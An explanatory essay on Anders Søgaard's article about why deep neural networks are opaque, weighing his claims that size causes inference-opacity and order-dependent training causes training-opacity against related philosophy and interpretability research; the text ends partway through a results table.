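# Anders Søgaard on the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks

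## What does Søgaard mean by opacity, and how does he test for its causes?

Deep neural networks are computer models that learn from examples to do things like translate text, read medical scans and run chatbots. People often call them opaque, or "black boxes", because even the engineers who build a network usually cannot say why it gave a particular answer. *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, by Anders Søgaard, a professor at the University of Copenhagen, examines where this opacity comes from. The *Canadian Journal of Philosophy* published the article online on 25 March 2024, in issue 53(3) of its 2023 volume. Philosophers had written a good deal about how opacity affects science, users' agency and developers' responsibility, but few had asked what causes it. Søgaard argues that there are two kinds of opacity with different causes. One comes from how many adjustable numbers a network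 has, and the other from the way training feeds it data in a particular order.

A neural network is a mathematical function arranged in layers of units. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and one more number (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple rule called an activation function. One common rule, the ReLU, replaces any negative sum with zero. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. A toy network with two inputs, one middle or "hidden" layer of two units, and a single output has nine parameters, because the two hidden units and the output each have two weights and a bias. Older spam filters had hundreds or thousands of parameters, while Søgaard puts modern large language models at tens or hundreds of billions.

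A training program sets these parameters, usually starting from random values. It runs a small batch of examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and shifts each one slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It then repeats this with the next batch, often going through the whole collection of examples several times.

### Five suspects

Søgaard wants to know which properties of networks are sufficient for opacity, meaning that having the property is enough to make a model opaque. He considers five that almost all deep networks share, each of which other writers have blamed:

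- Size is the number of parameters.
- Continuity means computing with values that can vary by any amount, such as 0.37, and not only with discrete symbols such as words or yes/no answers.
- Nonlinearity means that no weighted sum of the inputs can express the boundary between the cases a model puts in one class and the cases it puts in another.
- Instrumentality means relying on internal parameters that have no defined meaning of their own. An input may stand for a patient's age; a weight in a hidden layer does not stand for anything in that way.
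- Incrementality means learning from small batches of data, one after another, usually with a result that depends on their order.

The nine-parameter network has every property on this list except size, provided its training runs in batches.

Whether continuity makes networks opaque matters in practice because engineers can "binarize" a network, which means restricting its parameters to two possible values. This should help people understand the network if continuity is a source of opacity, but it will not make the network transparent otherwise.

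### Two kinds of opacity

Søgaard distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is *inference-opaque* when expert humans who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it predicts an output y from an input x. It is *training-opaque* when they cannot say how, in general, its parameters came out of its training data. Søgaard then tests whether each of the five suspected properties causes each kind of opacity, and so answers ten questions in all.

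He illustrates the split with a doctor who has to justify a cancer diagnosis. The doctor can cite features of the case at hand, such as a patch in the corner of the scan that looks like a tumor, or cite the cases they learned from, such as past patients with the same symptoms who had cancer. Researchers try to explain networks in the second way too, by estimating which training examples most affected a given prediction. They call these explanations "training data influence attributions".

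The analogy fits inference-opacity better than training-opacity. A doctor who cites past patients is still explaining one diagnosis, whereas the definition of training-opacity concerns how all the parameters came about. The two kinds of explanation are connected, since in an ordinary network past examples can affect a new prediction only through the parameters they helped to set. But someone could plausibly name the ten training scans that mattered most for one prediction and still be unable to explain how the network's parameters came about.

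The phrase "expert humans" in the definitions rules out opacity that is due only to lay ignorance. "Upon inspection" assumes that the experts can examine the model, so a company's secrecy about its product is a separate problem. "In general" means that explaining a single case is not enough. Creel had already argued for a requirement like this last one in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020). A very complex program may have one path that anyone can follow, such as the path from an input that immediately produces an error message, but it would be odd to call the whole program transparent for that reason.

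### Where the definitions sit among earlier ones

Much of the philosophical discussion goes back to Paul Humphreys's article *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008). Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all the elements of the process that matter for knowledge. The process is *essentially* opaque to that agent if the agent's nature makes it impossible to know them all. For example, a program is opaque to a student who has not yet read its code, and it is essentially opaque to humans if no human could ever check all its steps. When Søgaard discusses size, he puts a definition in quotation marks and credits it to this article. The sentence does not appear there, and it is closest to Humphreys's definition of essential opacity.

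Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys Opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, applies Humphreys's notion of opacity to large language models. On this account, a model is opaque only if the responsible person cannot survey the steps from input to output in a timely manner. Søgaard's definitions include no time condition, and they always refer to a human expert, whereas Humphreys lets the agent vary.

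Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that opacity can mean either a property of an AI system or the epistemic situation of the people who deal with it. Søgaard defines opacity by what experts can say, which is a fact about people, and then looks for its causes in the properties of networks. There is nothing wrong with this, but it leaves unstated the human limits that help explain why those properties cause opacity. For example, if size makes networks opaque, it does so for readers with roughly our memory and patience.

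Søgaard narrows his subject further with two distinctions from other philosophers. One is Creel's, which divides transparency into three forms. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. Someone can have one form without another. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt its data, and studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal this. Søgaard places both of his kinds of opacity at the functional level and does not discuss the other two.

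Creel partly anticipated Søgaard's split. In a footnote, she says that a machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one the system ends up with, and that functional transparency covers both. She invites others to subdivide further. But engineers usually know the learning algorithm well, because they wrote or chose it. Training-opacity means they can't say how that algorithm, working on this data, arrived at these parameters. When the order of the data matters, the missing knowledge looks a lot like knowledge of one particular run, which is Creel's third form of transparency. So training-opacity may not belong entirely at the level where Søgaard puts it.

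The other distinction, between internal and external opacity, comes from Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*. Suppose a researcher concludes that a network that classifies photographs of moles as harmless or cancerous relies on certain patterns of pigment. The internal problem is to verify that the network relies on those patterns. The external problem is to find evidence that the patterns are associated with cancer, and a researcher can often make progress on it with medical evidence, without looking inside the network. Søgaard considers only internal opacity. He describes external opacity as concerning how networks model the data, which is a little narrower than Sullivan's account, since she asks about the link between the model and the world.

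The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes *how-opacity*, which concerns how a network automatically changes its function in response to data, from *what-opacity*, which concerns what the network has learned. These resemble training-opacity and inference-opacity, respectively, but Søgaard calls the relation loose. Boge holds that what-opacity is unique to deep networks, while researchers commonly attribute inference-opacity to other learning methods as well, such as "stacked ensembles", which combine the outputs of several models. If Boge is right, what-opacity and inference-opacity cannot be quite the same, though Søgaard does not pursue the difference.

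### The test

Søgaard rejects testing whether a property causes opacity by removing it from a network and seeing whether the network becomes transparent. This test works only if opacity has a single source. He compares a book that is hard to read because of both its topic and its long sentences. Shortening the sentences would still leave a hard book, but it would be wrong to conclude that the long sentences didn't contribute to the difficulty.

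So Søgaard instead starts with a transparent machine learning model, such as a small decision tree or a small Naive Bayes classifier, adds the property in the most natural way, and checks whether the model becomes opaque. If it does, the property is a source of opacity, since nothing else has changed.

One of the article's reviewers pointed out that this is John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two situations that are alike in every respect but one. If an effect occurs in only one of them, the respect in which they differ is the cause of the effect or an indispensable part of the cause. The second possibility matters here because a property might make a small tree opaque only in combination with something already present in trees, and then it would not be sufficient by itself. Using two quite different starting models reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

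To judge whether a model has "become opaque", Søgaard relies on his own judgement, the reader's, and what machine learning researchers generally call transparent, rather than on experiments with human readers. That seems good enough for very small models.

### Two transparent models

A decision tree is a set of nested if-else rules that an algorithm learns from data. Søgaard's example, Model 1, sorts colored shapes. If the object is red, the model outputs 1 for a cylinder and 0 for a box. If the object is blue, the model outputs 0 for a cylinder and 1 for a box.

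Anyone can follow these rules, but the model is nonlinear. If red and cylinder are coded as 1, and blue and box as 0, a linear model would need numbers a, b and c that make a × color + b × shape + c positive for exactly the objects in class 1. The red cylinder and the blue box are in class 1, so a + b + c > 0 and c > 0, which add up to a + b + 2c > 0. The red box and the blue cylinder are not, so a + c ≤ 0 and b + c ≤ 0, which add up to a + b + 2c ≤ 0. The two sums contradict each other, so no such numbers exist.

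Naive Bayes multiplies the prior probability of each class by the likelihood of each observed feature given that class, treating the features as independent once the class is known, and picks the class with the larger product. Søgaard's Model 2 uses only shape. Its prior for class 1 is 0.5, and its likelihoods are P(box | 1) = 0.9, P(cylinder | 1) = 0.1, P(box | 0) = 0.5 and P(cylinder | 0) = 0.5. The article misprints the last of these as P(cylinder | 5) = 0.1, but the value must be 0.5 for the two probabilities in class 0 to sum to one. With 0.1, a cylinder would also be equally likely in either class, and the model could not classify cylinders as Søgaard reports.

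With the corrected value the arithmetic is short:

P(1 | box) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.70 ≈ 0.64

P(1 | cylinder) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.05 / 0.30 ≈ 0.17

Boxes therefore go into class 1 and cylinders into class 0, whatever their color.

| Object | Model 1 output | Model 2 probability of class 1 | Model 2 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cylinder | 1 | 0.17 | 0 |
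| Red box | 0 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Blue cylinder | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Blue box | 1 | 0.64 | 1 |

Model 2 is continuous, because it uses probabilities, and it is linear, because taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. A box adds about 0.59 to the score for class 1, a cylinder subtracts about 1.61, and the model outputs 1 when the total is above zero. Every Naive Bayes classifier over color and shape is linear in this way, so none could reproduce Model 1.

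Both models are also transparent in training. Suppose Model 2 learned from ten objects in each class, with nine boxes in class 1 and five in class 0. The likelihoods 0.9 and 0.5 are those counts divided by ten, so anyone can check them by hand, and the order of the objects does not affect them. Standard algorithms for learning decision trees also work from statistics of the whole dataset, so they do not depend on the order of the examples either.

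### What the test can and cannot settle

These two models already settle part of the test. Model 1 is nonlinear and Model 2 is continuous, but both are transparent, so neither property always produces opacity. One good counterexample is enough to refute a claim that a property always suffices, so it hardly matters that these models are tiny.

Søgaard's test covers few of the twenty-six possible combinations of two or more of the five properties. It covers those only because a tree is already nonlinear and Naive Bayes is already continuous before he adds anything. A property that leaves one small model as readable as before may still add to the opacity of a network that has the other four. Similarly, a reader may cope with long sentences on a familiar topic, and with short sentences on an obscure one, but give up on a book that has both long sentences and an obscure topic. Neither feature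 is enough on its own to make a book hard, though removing either one would help.

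## Is size what makes a network's predictions hard to explain?

Of the five properties, Søgaard finds that only size is sufficient for inference-opacity. His argument starts from the limits of human memory. Nobody can get to know billions of parameters one by one, or hold them in short-term memory while working out how a network got from an input to an output. Even telling whether two networks compute the same function can be hard, because the order of the hidden units in a layer is arbitrary. If someone shuffles ten hidden units and moves their weights along with them, the outputs stay the same, and there are 3,628,800 ways to order ten units. (The article counts orderings of parameters instead of units, but shuffling individual weights would usually change the outputs.)

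He then applies his test by enlarging a small, transparent model. He expects many machine learning researchers to say that a Naive Bayes classifier stays transparent even with a million parameters, because a reader could go through its independent features one at a time and pick out those that matter. He answers that this helps only when a few features decide the outcome. If a classifier separates positive from negative movie reviews, a positive review of 50 words might contain four positive words and two negative ones, and one of 100 words might contain eight positive and four negative. Saying that these eight words outweigh these four still explains the prediction, though crudely. As reviews get longer, they come to contain more relevant words than anyone can keep in mind. Similarly, most people would get lost in a decision tree with millions of nested if-else rules.

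But the review example is about the length of the input. A classifier with a million-word vocabulary uses at most 50 of those words to classify a 50-word review. A balanced tree with about a million endpoints reaches any answer after 20 yes/no questions, since 2^20 = 1,048,576. So an expert could explain many individual predictions of a very large model. The case for size therefore depends heavily on the words "in general" in the definition of inference-opacity.

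### Large models with short descriptions

Some very large models are easy to explain, even in general. Model 1, the small tree that sorts colored shapes, outputs 1 when an object is both red and a cylinder, or neither, which means the object has an even number of those two features. A tree that applies the same rule to 20 yes/no features has to check all 20 every time, because changing any one of them changes the output. That tree needs 1,048,576 endpoints, but the same one-sentence rule still explains all of its outputs.

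Søgaard could reply that an expert has to find this sentence "upon inspection", and that someone reading a million rules might miss it. That seems fair, but then opacity depends on whether a short description exists and whether people can find it, not only on the number of parameters. Søgaard comes close to this view when he stresses that many problems have no "sparse" solution, meaning one that uses few features, but the even-number rule is short even though it uses all 20 features.

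*Mathematical Informatics* (2026) treats a succinct algorithm, one much shorter than the program that carries it out, as a strong form of explainability. It argues that most sufficiently large programs have no such algorithm, and that typical parameter settings of large neural networks should not be expected to have one either. This supports Søgaard in the case of a randomly chosen network.

However, training does not choose parameters at random. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) reports that random starting weights have no structure to compress, and that training lowers their algorithmic complexity, roughly the length of the shortest program that could produce them. It tested a simple network trained on pictures of clothing and a small vision model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles. Training leaves the number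 of parameters unchanged, so networks with equally many parameters can differ in the complexity of their weights. The shortest description of a trained network could still be far too long for anyone to read.

### Continuity and nonlinearity

Model 2 already shows that continuity is not enough to cause either kind of opacity, but someone might object that probabilities are a special case because people use them every day. Søgaard replies with the perceptron, a one-layer network that adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. Its weights are not probabilities, but passing the total through the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, gives logistic regression, whose output people can read as a probability. He also imagines a decision tree that gives one answer for people over five feet tall and older than 15, and another for everyone else. Height and age are continuous, but the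 rule is easy to follow. These examples seem to answer the objection.

Model 1 likewise rules out nonlinearity. Søgaard adds that the ReLU is a familiar kind of function, since simple tax systems also apply one rule up to a threshold and another above it. To show that people can follow two such steps in a row, he gives this example:

f(x) = 3x + 4 if x > 30, and x otherwise

g(x) = 4f(x) + 3 if f(x) > 15, and x otherwise

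If x is at most 15, neither condition holds and the result is x. If x is above 15 but no more than 30, only the second condition holds and the result is 4x + 3. If x is above 30, both hold and the result is 4(3x + 4) + 3 = 12x + 19. So 10 stays 10, 20 becomes 83 and 40 becomes 499. Real ReLUs don't jump at their thresholds as these rules do, but the argument doesn't depend on that difference.

Søgaard accepts that a long enough chain would be hard to follow, and counts this as an effect of size. But the difficulty can grow much faster than the number of parameters. Each new rule can split every existing range of x in two, so a chain of 20 rules containing only about a hundred numbers can have over a million ranges, each with its own formula. This requires nonlinearity, because a chain of linear rules always reduces to a single rule of the form ax + b.

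The philosopher John Zerilli gave linearity a larger role in 2022. In the passage Søgaard quotes, a model is *fathomable* if a person can contemplate all of it at once, and *intelligible* if a person can inspect it, even if only piece by piece. A small linear model is both, a very large linear model is only intelligible, and a deep network is neither. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) describes a third, weaker notion of Zerilli's, *tractability*, which applies to every model that can run on a computer.

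Søgaard's counterexample is a rule that reports whether Model 2, the small Naive Bayes classifier, is confident. It returns "confident" if the probability of class 1 is above 0.8 or below 0.2. Of Model 2's two possible results, only the 0.17 for cylinders counts as confident. Søgaard says this rule is nonlinear but anyone can understand it, so linearity cannot be what makes a model intelligible.

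The example needs a small change because Model 2 uses only shape, and a linear model could express "confident if it is a cylinder". Adding a second feature can make the rule nonlinear in the inputs too. Suppose the classes are equally common, and each of two features has a 0.8 chance of being "yes" in class 1 and a 0.2 chance in class 0. The probability of class 1 is then about 0.94 with two yeses, 0.5 with one and 0.06 with none. The classifier is confident exactly when the features agree, which is the pattern of Model 1, and the rule is still easy to understand.

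It is less clear that Zerilli has to disagree. The quoted passage says that linearity is enough to make a model intelligible, but not that it is necessary. It also places long rule lists and large ensembles in the middle, though these are often nonlinear. Duede even cites random forests, which are collections of decision trees, as complex "linear" models that remain intelligible. Random forests are not linear, but people can read what each question in a tree is about.

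Søgaard's second objection to Zerilli is that networks can generally be translated into decision trees, so if networks are always unintelligible, trees should be too. He thinks only size can resolve this paradox. But the tree can be far larger than the network, so the translation doesn't show that a network is as readable as a tree with the same number of parameters.

### Do the hidden parts need a meaning?

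Duede says that networks are fully transparent in a mathematical sense, since anyone with access can look up every weight. But people usually cannot interpret the trained network in terms of the thing it models, which is the complaint about instrumentality. In an ordinary linear regression, by contrast, each variable stands for something that researchers observed.

Søgaard replies that a hidden unit is like a compound variable, and that scientists use these all the time. Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass is volume times density. Including a question about mass does not make a small decision tree opaque. He also points to k-means, which researchers traditionally call transparent even though the clusters it sorts data into need not match any real-world category. If someone objects that hidden units combine far more variables than momentum does, he answers that the problem is again size.

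Mass is not a very good test of whether instrumentality is sufficient for inference-opacity, because mass has a name and a role in physics, and a hidden unit usually has neither. K-means is a better test, but the center of a cluster still has readable coordinates, such as an average height and weight. An even better one would be a small decision tree that predicts heart attacks and has a split on whether 0.37 × age − 1.2 × weight is above some number. The combination means nothing in particular, but an expert could say exactly how it affects the prediction. If that counts as saying why the tree predicts what it does, Søgaard is right that instrumentality isn't sufficient.

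Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, accept only half of Søgaard's verdict. They name size and instrumentality as the main sources of opacity in deep learning, and cite Søgaard for the first. For the second, they cite Boge's earlier description of weights, biases and activations as "merely adjustable parameters devoid of content". In their view, explanations of networks have to simplify something too big to grasp, give meaning to parameters that have none, or bring out a recognizable overall pattern. They do not answer Søgaard's examples of small instrumental models.

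Much of this dispute is about what an answer to "why" should contain. The formula in the heart attack tree explains how the tree reaches its output, but not what the odd combination of age and weight tracks in the patient, if anything. Boge treats what a model has learned as a separate problem from understanding the model, so he could accept that the small tree is inference-transparent and still say that something about it is opaque. Søgaard's restriction to internal opacity makes his verdict easier to defend, but it mostly doesn't address Boge's problem.

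### Does "size" explain too much?

Søgaard attributes long chains of ReLUs, high-dimensional inputs and complicated mixtures of variables to size. If every hard combination counts as size, no example could refute his thesis. He discusses a related problem in a footnote. For some tasks with N inputs, a network with one hidden layer needs 2^(N−1) + 1 parameters (32,769 for 16 inputs), while a deeper network needs only a number proportional to N. He grants that depth adds complexity because it brings more interactions, and that a product of sine waves is harder to grasp than a sum of integers. He says that one design may need a million parameters to express what another expresses in a thousand, but that opacity still results from size across such designs.

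Søgaard defines size as the number of parameters, so his thesis that size makes a network's predictions hard to explain could be false. The thousand-parameter network might be harder to understand than the larger one, because it does the same task in a more complicated way. If he then counted that complexity as part of the network's size, his thesis would mean little more than that complex models are hard to understand.

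Søgaard answers the objection that the five properties cause opacity together. He says that not every deep network has all five, since some have no nonlinear activation functions and others use binary parameters. All the relevant networks are large, instrumental and incremental, but so are several other algorithms, including online random forests, which update their trees as new data arrive. Researchers usually consider these algorithms inference-transparent, so he concludes that instrumentality and incrementality don't cause inference-opacity, even together.

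This example is a problem for Søgaard, because if *large* online random forests are transparent, then size is not sufficient for inference-opacity. He then says that small ones are clearly transparent, which avoids the problem, but we can't tell from small forests whether instrumentality makes a large model more opaque.

The networks without nonlinear activation functions are a bigger problem. One with two inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, one output and no biases has 2,000 + 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 1,003,000 weights. Each layer only multiplies and adds, so the whole network is equivalent to a × (first input) + b × (second input), and a computer can find a and b almost immediately. Those two numbers explain the network exactly, despite its size. Putting ReLUs between the layers removes this shortcut. So here size produces opacity only when combined with nonlinearity, as the objection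 said.

### Networks with a few hundred parameters

Søgaard's other reply is a "bold empirical hypothesis" that no small models are inference-opaque. He has found no counterexample in the literature, no matter how instrumental the model or how incremental its training. The hypothesis makes his position testable, although he never says how small a model must be to count as small.

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, released *AlgZoo*, a set of tiny trained networks, as a challenge to people who try to reverse-engineer networks. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks. ARC spent the most time on those that read a sequence of numbers, one at a time, and give the position of the second-largest.

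| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | How far ARC understood the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | Fully |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less fully, with some doubt |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly |

The smallest model compares a multiple of the first number with a multiple of the second. The multipliers depend on which of six regions the pair of numbers falls in. ARC checked each region and found that in four of them the multipliers can't cause a mistake. In the other two, the multipliers are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the model can go wrong only when the two numbers are almost the same. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

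Checking every region does not work for the 432-parameter model, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. ARC instead tried to work out what individual hidden units do. One unit roughly tracks the largest number seen up to a couple of steps earlier, and others help to compute the largest number with one left out. The researchers explained 5 of the 16 hidden units this way, but most of the others have denser connections. They also built a network by hand that does the task with 99% accuracy, but could not match most of the trained model's units to it. Volunteers have since explained more of the model's behavior, though not all of it.

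ARC's standard is much stricter than Søgaard's. Under it, researchers fully understand a model only if they can deduce its accuracy from its weights, using an explanation that doesn't rely on more coincidences than training could have produced. Someone could explain why the 432-parameter model generally gives the outputs it does without meeting that standard, so the result does not refute the hypothesis, though it does make it look less safe. In a Naive Bayes spam filter with 432 parameters, by contrast, each parameter measures how common a word is in one kind of email. If Søgaard calls 432 parameters large, he still has to explain why one model of that size is so much harder to understand than another.

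Søgaard writes in his abstract that each kind of opacity "stems from only one of these five properties". He later admits that he has no proof that size is the only sufficient source, because a proof would have to go through every possible source. The two statements are compatible, since the abstract covers only the five properties. But "stems from" suggests that the four properties other than size contribute nothing to inference-opacity, which his test cannot show.

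### Is this opacity unique to networks?

If inference-opacity comes from size, any large enough model could have it. Søgaard concludes that nothing about the opacity of deep networks is unique to them, and he presents this as a challenge to Boge's claim about what-opacity. As evidence, he lists five other algorithms that are large, instrumental and incremental, including online random forests and several kernel methods, which work by measuring how similar data points are.

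Scientific simulations partly support Søgaard. They were Humphreys's original example of opacity, because people cannot directly check most of their steps. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that simulations of the hot plasma around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the center of our galaxy, are opaque in a slightly different way. They borrow the philosopher Eric Winsberg's description of climate models, in which modelers do not always fully understand why a model succeeds or fails. They trace the additional problems in some proposed uses of machine learning in black hole imaging to the opacity and bias of these simulations, not to the opacity of the machine learning.

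The handbook chapter *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* holds that machine learning models have increased epistemic opacity. Søgaard can accept a difference of degree, since networks can be bigger. Boge claims a difference in kind, and simulations are weak evidence against that claim. The people who write a plasma simulation choose variables that stand for things like density and magnetic field, so they know what its parts mean even when they cannot follow the computation. With a trained network, researchers have to find out what the parts mean, if they mean anything. Other learning methods with hidden variables are a better comparison, because people also have to interpret what those methods have learned.

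## Why is it hard to say how training produced a network?

Søgaard traces training-opacity to incrementality, which he thinks other writers have mostly overlooked as a source of opacity. He argues that a network's parameters depend on the order of its training data, which developers usually don't record. He thinks even a network with two parameters is training-opaque, because millions of examples may have affected each parameter, some of them several times, and a different order could have produced different values.

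Size alone does not make it hard to explain how training produced a model. In a Naive Bayes classifier with a million parameters, each one is still a simple proportion, as in the small Model 2. If 300 of the 10,000 positive movie reviews in the training data contain the word "superb", the parameter for that word is 0.03, however many other parameters there are. Søgaard admits that predicting the whole model may be hard, but he takes training-opacity to be about explaining individual parameters.

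### The same data in a different order

A perceptron with two weights and no bias can show the effect of training order. It scores each point by taking the weighted sum of the point's two coordinates, then assigns class +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The weights start at (0, 0). Whenever the perceptron gets a point wrong or scores it 0, the training rule multiplies the point by its label and adds the result to the weights.

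The training data are (1, 0) and (1, 1), both labeled +1, and (−1, −1), labeled −1. If (1, 0) comes first, its score is 0, so the weights become (1, 0). The other two points then get the right scores, 1 and −1, and nothing changes again. The first point also settles the outcome in every other order:

| First point | Final weights | Score of a new point at (−1, 2) | Class of the new point |
|---|---|---|---|
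| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | +1 |
| (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | 1 | +1 |

All three runs fit the training data perfectly, but their predictions for the new point differ. Someone who finds the weights (1, 1) cannot tell which of two points came first. With a log of the order, they could trace every step.

Søgaard uses a thought experiment to argue that incrementality does not cause inference-opacity. Some training algorithms, like the perceptron's, change the weights only after an error. Suppose one of them starts from random weights and arrives at network A after many examples. By a very unlikely coincidence, another network, B, could start with A's final weights without having seen any data. A and B are the same function with the same parameters, so they must be equally hard to read. In the example above, a perceptron that happened to start at (1, 1) would make no errors,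 so it would end up identical to one that learned those weights.

This shows that inference-opacity depends only on a network's parameters, not on how it got them. But the thought experiment can't rule out that incremental training may tend to produce parameters that are harder to read than those from some other method.

Some incremental algorithms produce the same model whatever order the examples arrive in. Søgaard's example is ID5R, a 1989 algorithm that updates a decision tree as examples arrive and, unlike the related ID4 and ID5, guarantees the same tree in any order. He therefore says that incrementality is sufficient for training-opacity only "in the absence of convergence guarantees". That wording is a little loose, because an algorithm can have a convergence guarantee and still depend on order. The perceptron rule is guaranteed to eventually find weights that fit the data, if such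 weights exist, but it finds different ones in different orders. The problem is therefore dependence on order, which training in small batches usually introduces.

### Is order the only source?

In a footnote, Søgaard says that k-means, a clustering method, is training-opaque because its result depends on its random starting point. This suggests that training can be opaque even when the order of the data doesn't matter, since standard k-means uses all the data at every step. It assigns each point to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats. Suppose four points form a rectangle 4 units wide and 2 high, and k-means has to find two clusters. If the centers start at the two bottom corners, it finds a left pair and a right pair. If they start at the two left corners, it finds a top pair and a bottom pair. Nobody could explain the result without knowing where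 the centers started.

The same can happen with networks. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, using all 50,000 training pictures at every step. It reached 95.68% accuracy, about as good as a strong version trained in small batches. When they also removed the random alterations that researchers usually make to the pictures, accuracy stayed above 95%. Training this way took more steps and some extra constraints. The results mean that a network can work well without any batch order, though it still needs starting weights.

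Those starting weights can matter a great deal. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks with the same data order and random choices, but slightly changed one network in each pair. In a small image classifier, changing a single weight at the start was enough to make the two networks diverge. Mixing the weights of the two trained networks gave a much worse network than either, and reordering the hidden units to match did not help. The same changes had much less effect when the researchers made them 0.5% of the way through training.

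A record of a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples may still leave out some sources of randomness. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) also lists random alterations to the training examples and tiny variations in individual computing operations. In one test, the variations in computing changed an operation's output by only 0.003%. Developers can only switch these variations off, because saving a random seed does not reproduce them.

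Søgaard is right that a model is training-opaque if it depends on the order of its training data and nobody has kept that order. But random initialization is an equally good reason to call a model training-opaque, and it is not one of his five properties. He could stretch "incrementality" to include the starting weights, but then networks that train on all the data at once would count as incremental too.

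### What if nothing is missing from the record?

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that training-opacity can persist even when no records are lost. They define *learning opacity* as a lack of understanding of how the weights change during training and of the phenomena these changes produce. One such phenomenon is "grokking", in which a network suddenly starts to do well on new examples long after it has fit its training data. Researchers can have the algorithm, the data, the settings and the code, and still not understand why grokking happens.

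Stein and Raidl name three features of training that contribute to learning opacity, all of which also appear in complex natural systems:

- Training is sensitive to how developers choose the initial weights. In one experiment they cite, a network learned with one method of drawing random weights and failed to learn with another, though the two methods differed in only one number.
- Training involves feedback. Each weight's update depends on all the other weights, and then affects their next updates. This makes it hard to derive a useful theory, so researchers rely on experiments and statistics.
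- Training is sensitive to the data and their order. In another experiment they cite, an invisible change to one training image flipped a network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

They illustrate sensitivity to the starting point with a formula from population biology, in which x becomes 4x(1 − x) at each step. Starting from 0.51, it gives about 0.530 after ten steps; starting from 0.52, about 0.996. Each step is easy to check, but hardly anyone could guess the results without doing the arithmetic. Similarly, someone with a log of a billion updates could replay a training run without being able to say, in general, why it went as it did. The perceptron's log works as an explanation because it contains only one update.

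This is a problem for Søgaard, who writes that what led a network to its function is inaccessible without the training history, "but not in its presence". Someone can have access to a history without being able to explain it. Stein and Raidl go too far in the other direction when they say that learning opacity is not a matter of cognitive limitation. Much of their case is about "pragmatic understanding", which includes being able to foresee the main consequences of a setup without exact calculation. That ability depends on how much a person can work out in their head. They also ask a broader question than Søgaard does, as they point out. Someone could explain how the data led to the parameters in one small run and still be puzzled by grokking.

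### Models that change after release

Developers often keep training a model after people have started to use it, for example because a hospital's patients have changed. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, imagines a doctor who enters the same symptoms for two patients and gets different diagnoses because the model was updated between the two cases. *Update opacity* occurs when experts cannot say why, in general, the current version gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. Two hospitals' copies of a model can also become different, even if both learn from the same new cases, because the cases may arrive in a different order.

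Hatherley classes update opacity as a kind of inference-opacity. The perceptron suggests that this is mostly right. Suppose the version with weights (1, 0) is trained on a new point at (−1, 2), labeled +1. It misclassifies this point, so the weights become (0, 2). A point at (1, −1) now moves from class +1 to class −1. No training log is needed to explain this change, because both versions are readable. The old one used only the first coordinate, and the new one uses only the second. But Hatherley also describes update opacity as a failure to understand *how* an update changed a system. Understanding that would require knowing which new cases made the difference, which is a question about training.

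One remedy Hatherley considers is for developers to give users an "update card" that lists what has changed, but the card would describe the model in general and would not explain a particular reversed diagnosis. Another is software that tries to explain why the old and new versions gave different answers. He expects such explanations to be only approximate and warns that they could make users overconfident.

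### Tracing predictions to training data

Researchers have made the most progress on the narrower question of how a model's predictions would change if certain examples had been missing from its training data. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without them, but this takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which studies how language models learn grammar, needed about 5,700 GPU-hours to check its estimates by retraining.

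In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) estimate how training examples affect a prediction by working backward through a recorded training run. They fix the starting state and the data order, so that only the data can change the result, and calculate how a tiny change in the weight given to each example would affect one prediction. Adding up these effects gives an estimate for any set of examples. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes that a single backward pass is enough to estimate the effect of removing any subset of the data.

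Two later studies tested the limits of this approach. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, estimated the effect of omitting one example from one update. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic and used Ilyas and Engstrom's method to trace how the models learned to add and then multiply. All three teams compared their estimates with actual retraining. A rank correlation of 1 means the estimates put the effects in exactly the right order, and 0 means they did no better than chance.

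| Study | Model and training | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Small image classifier, 1% of data removed | 0.96 |
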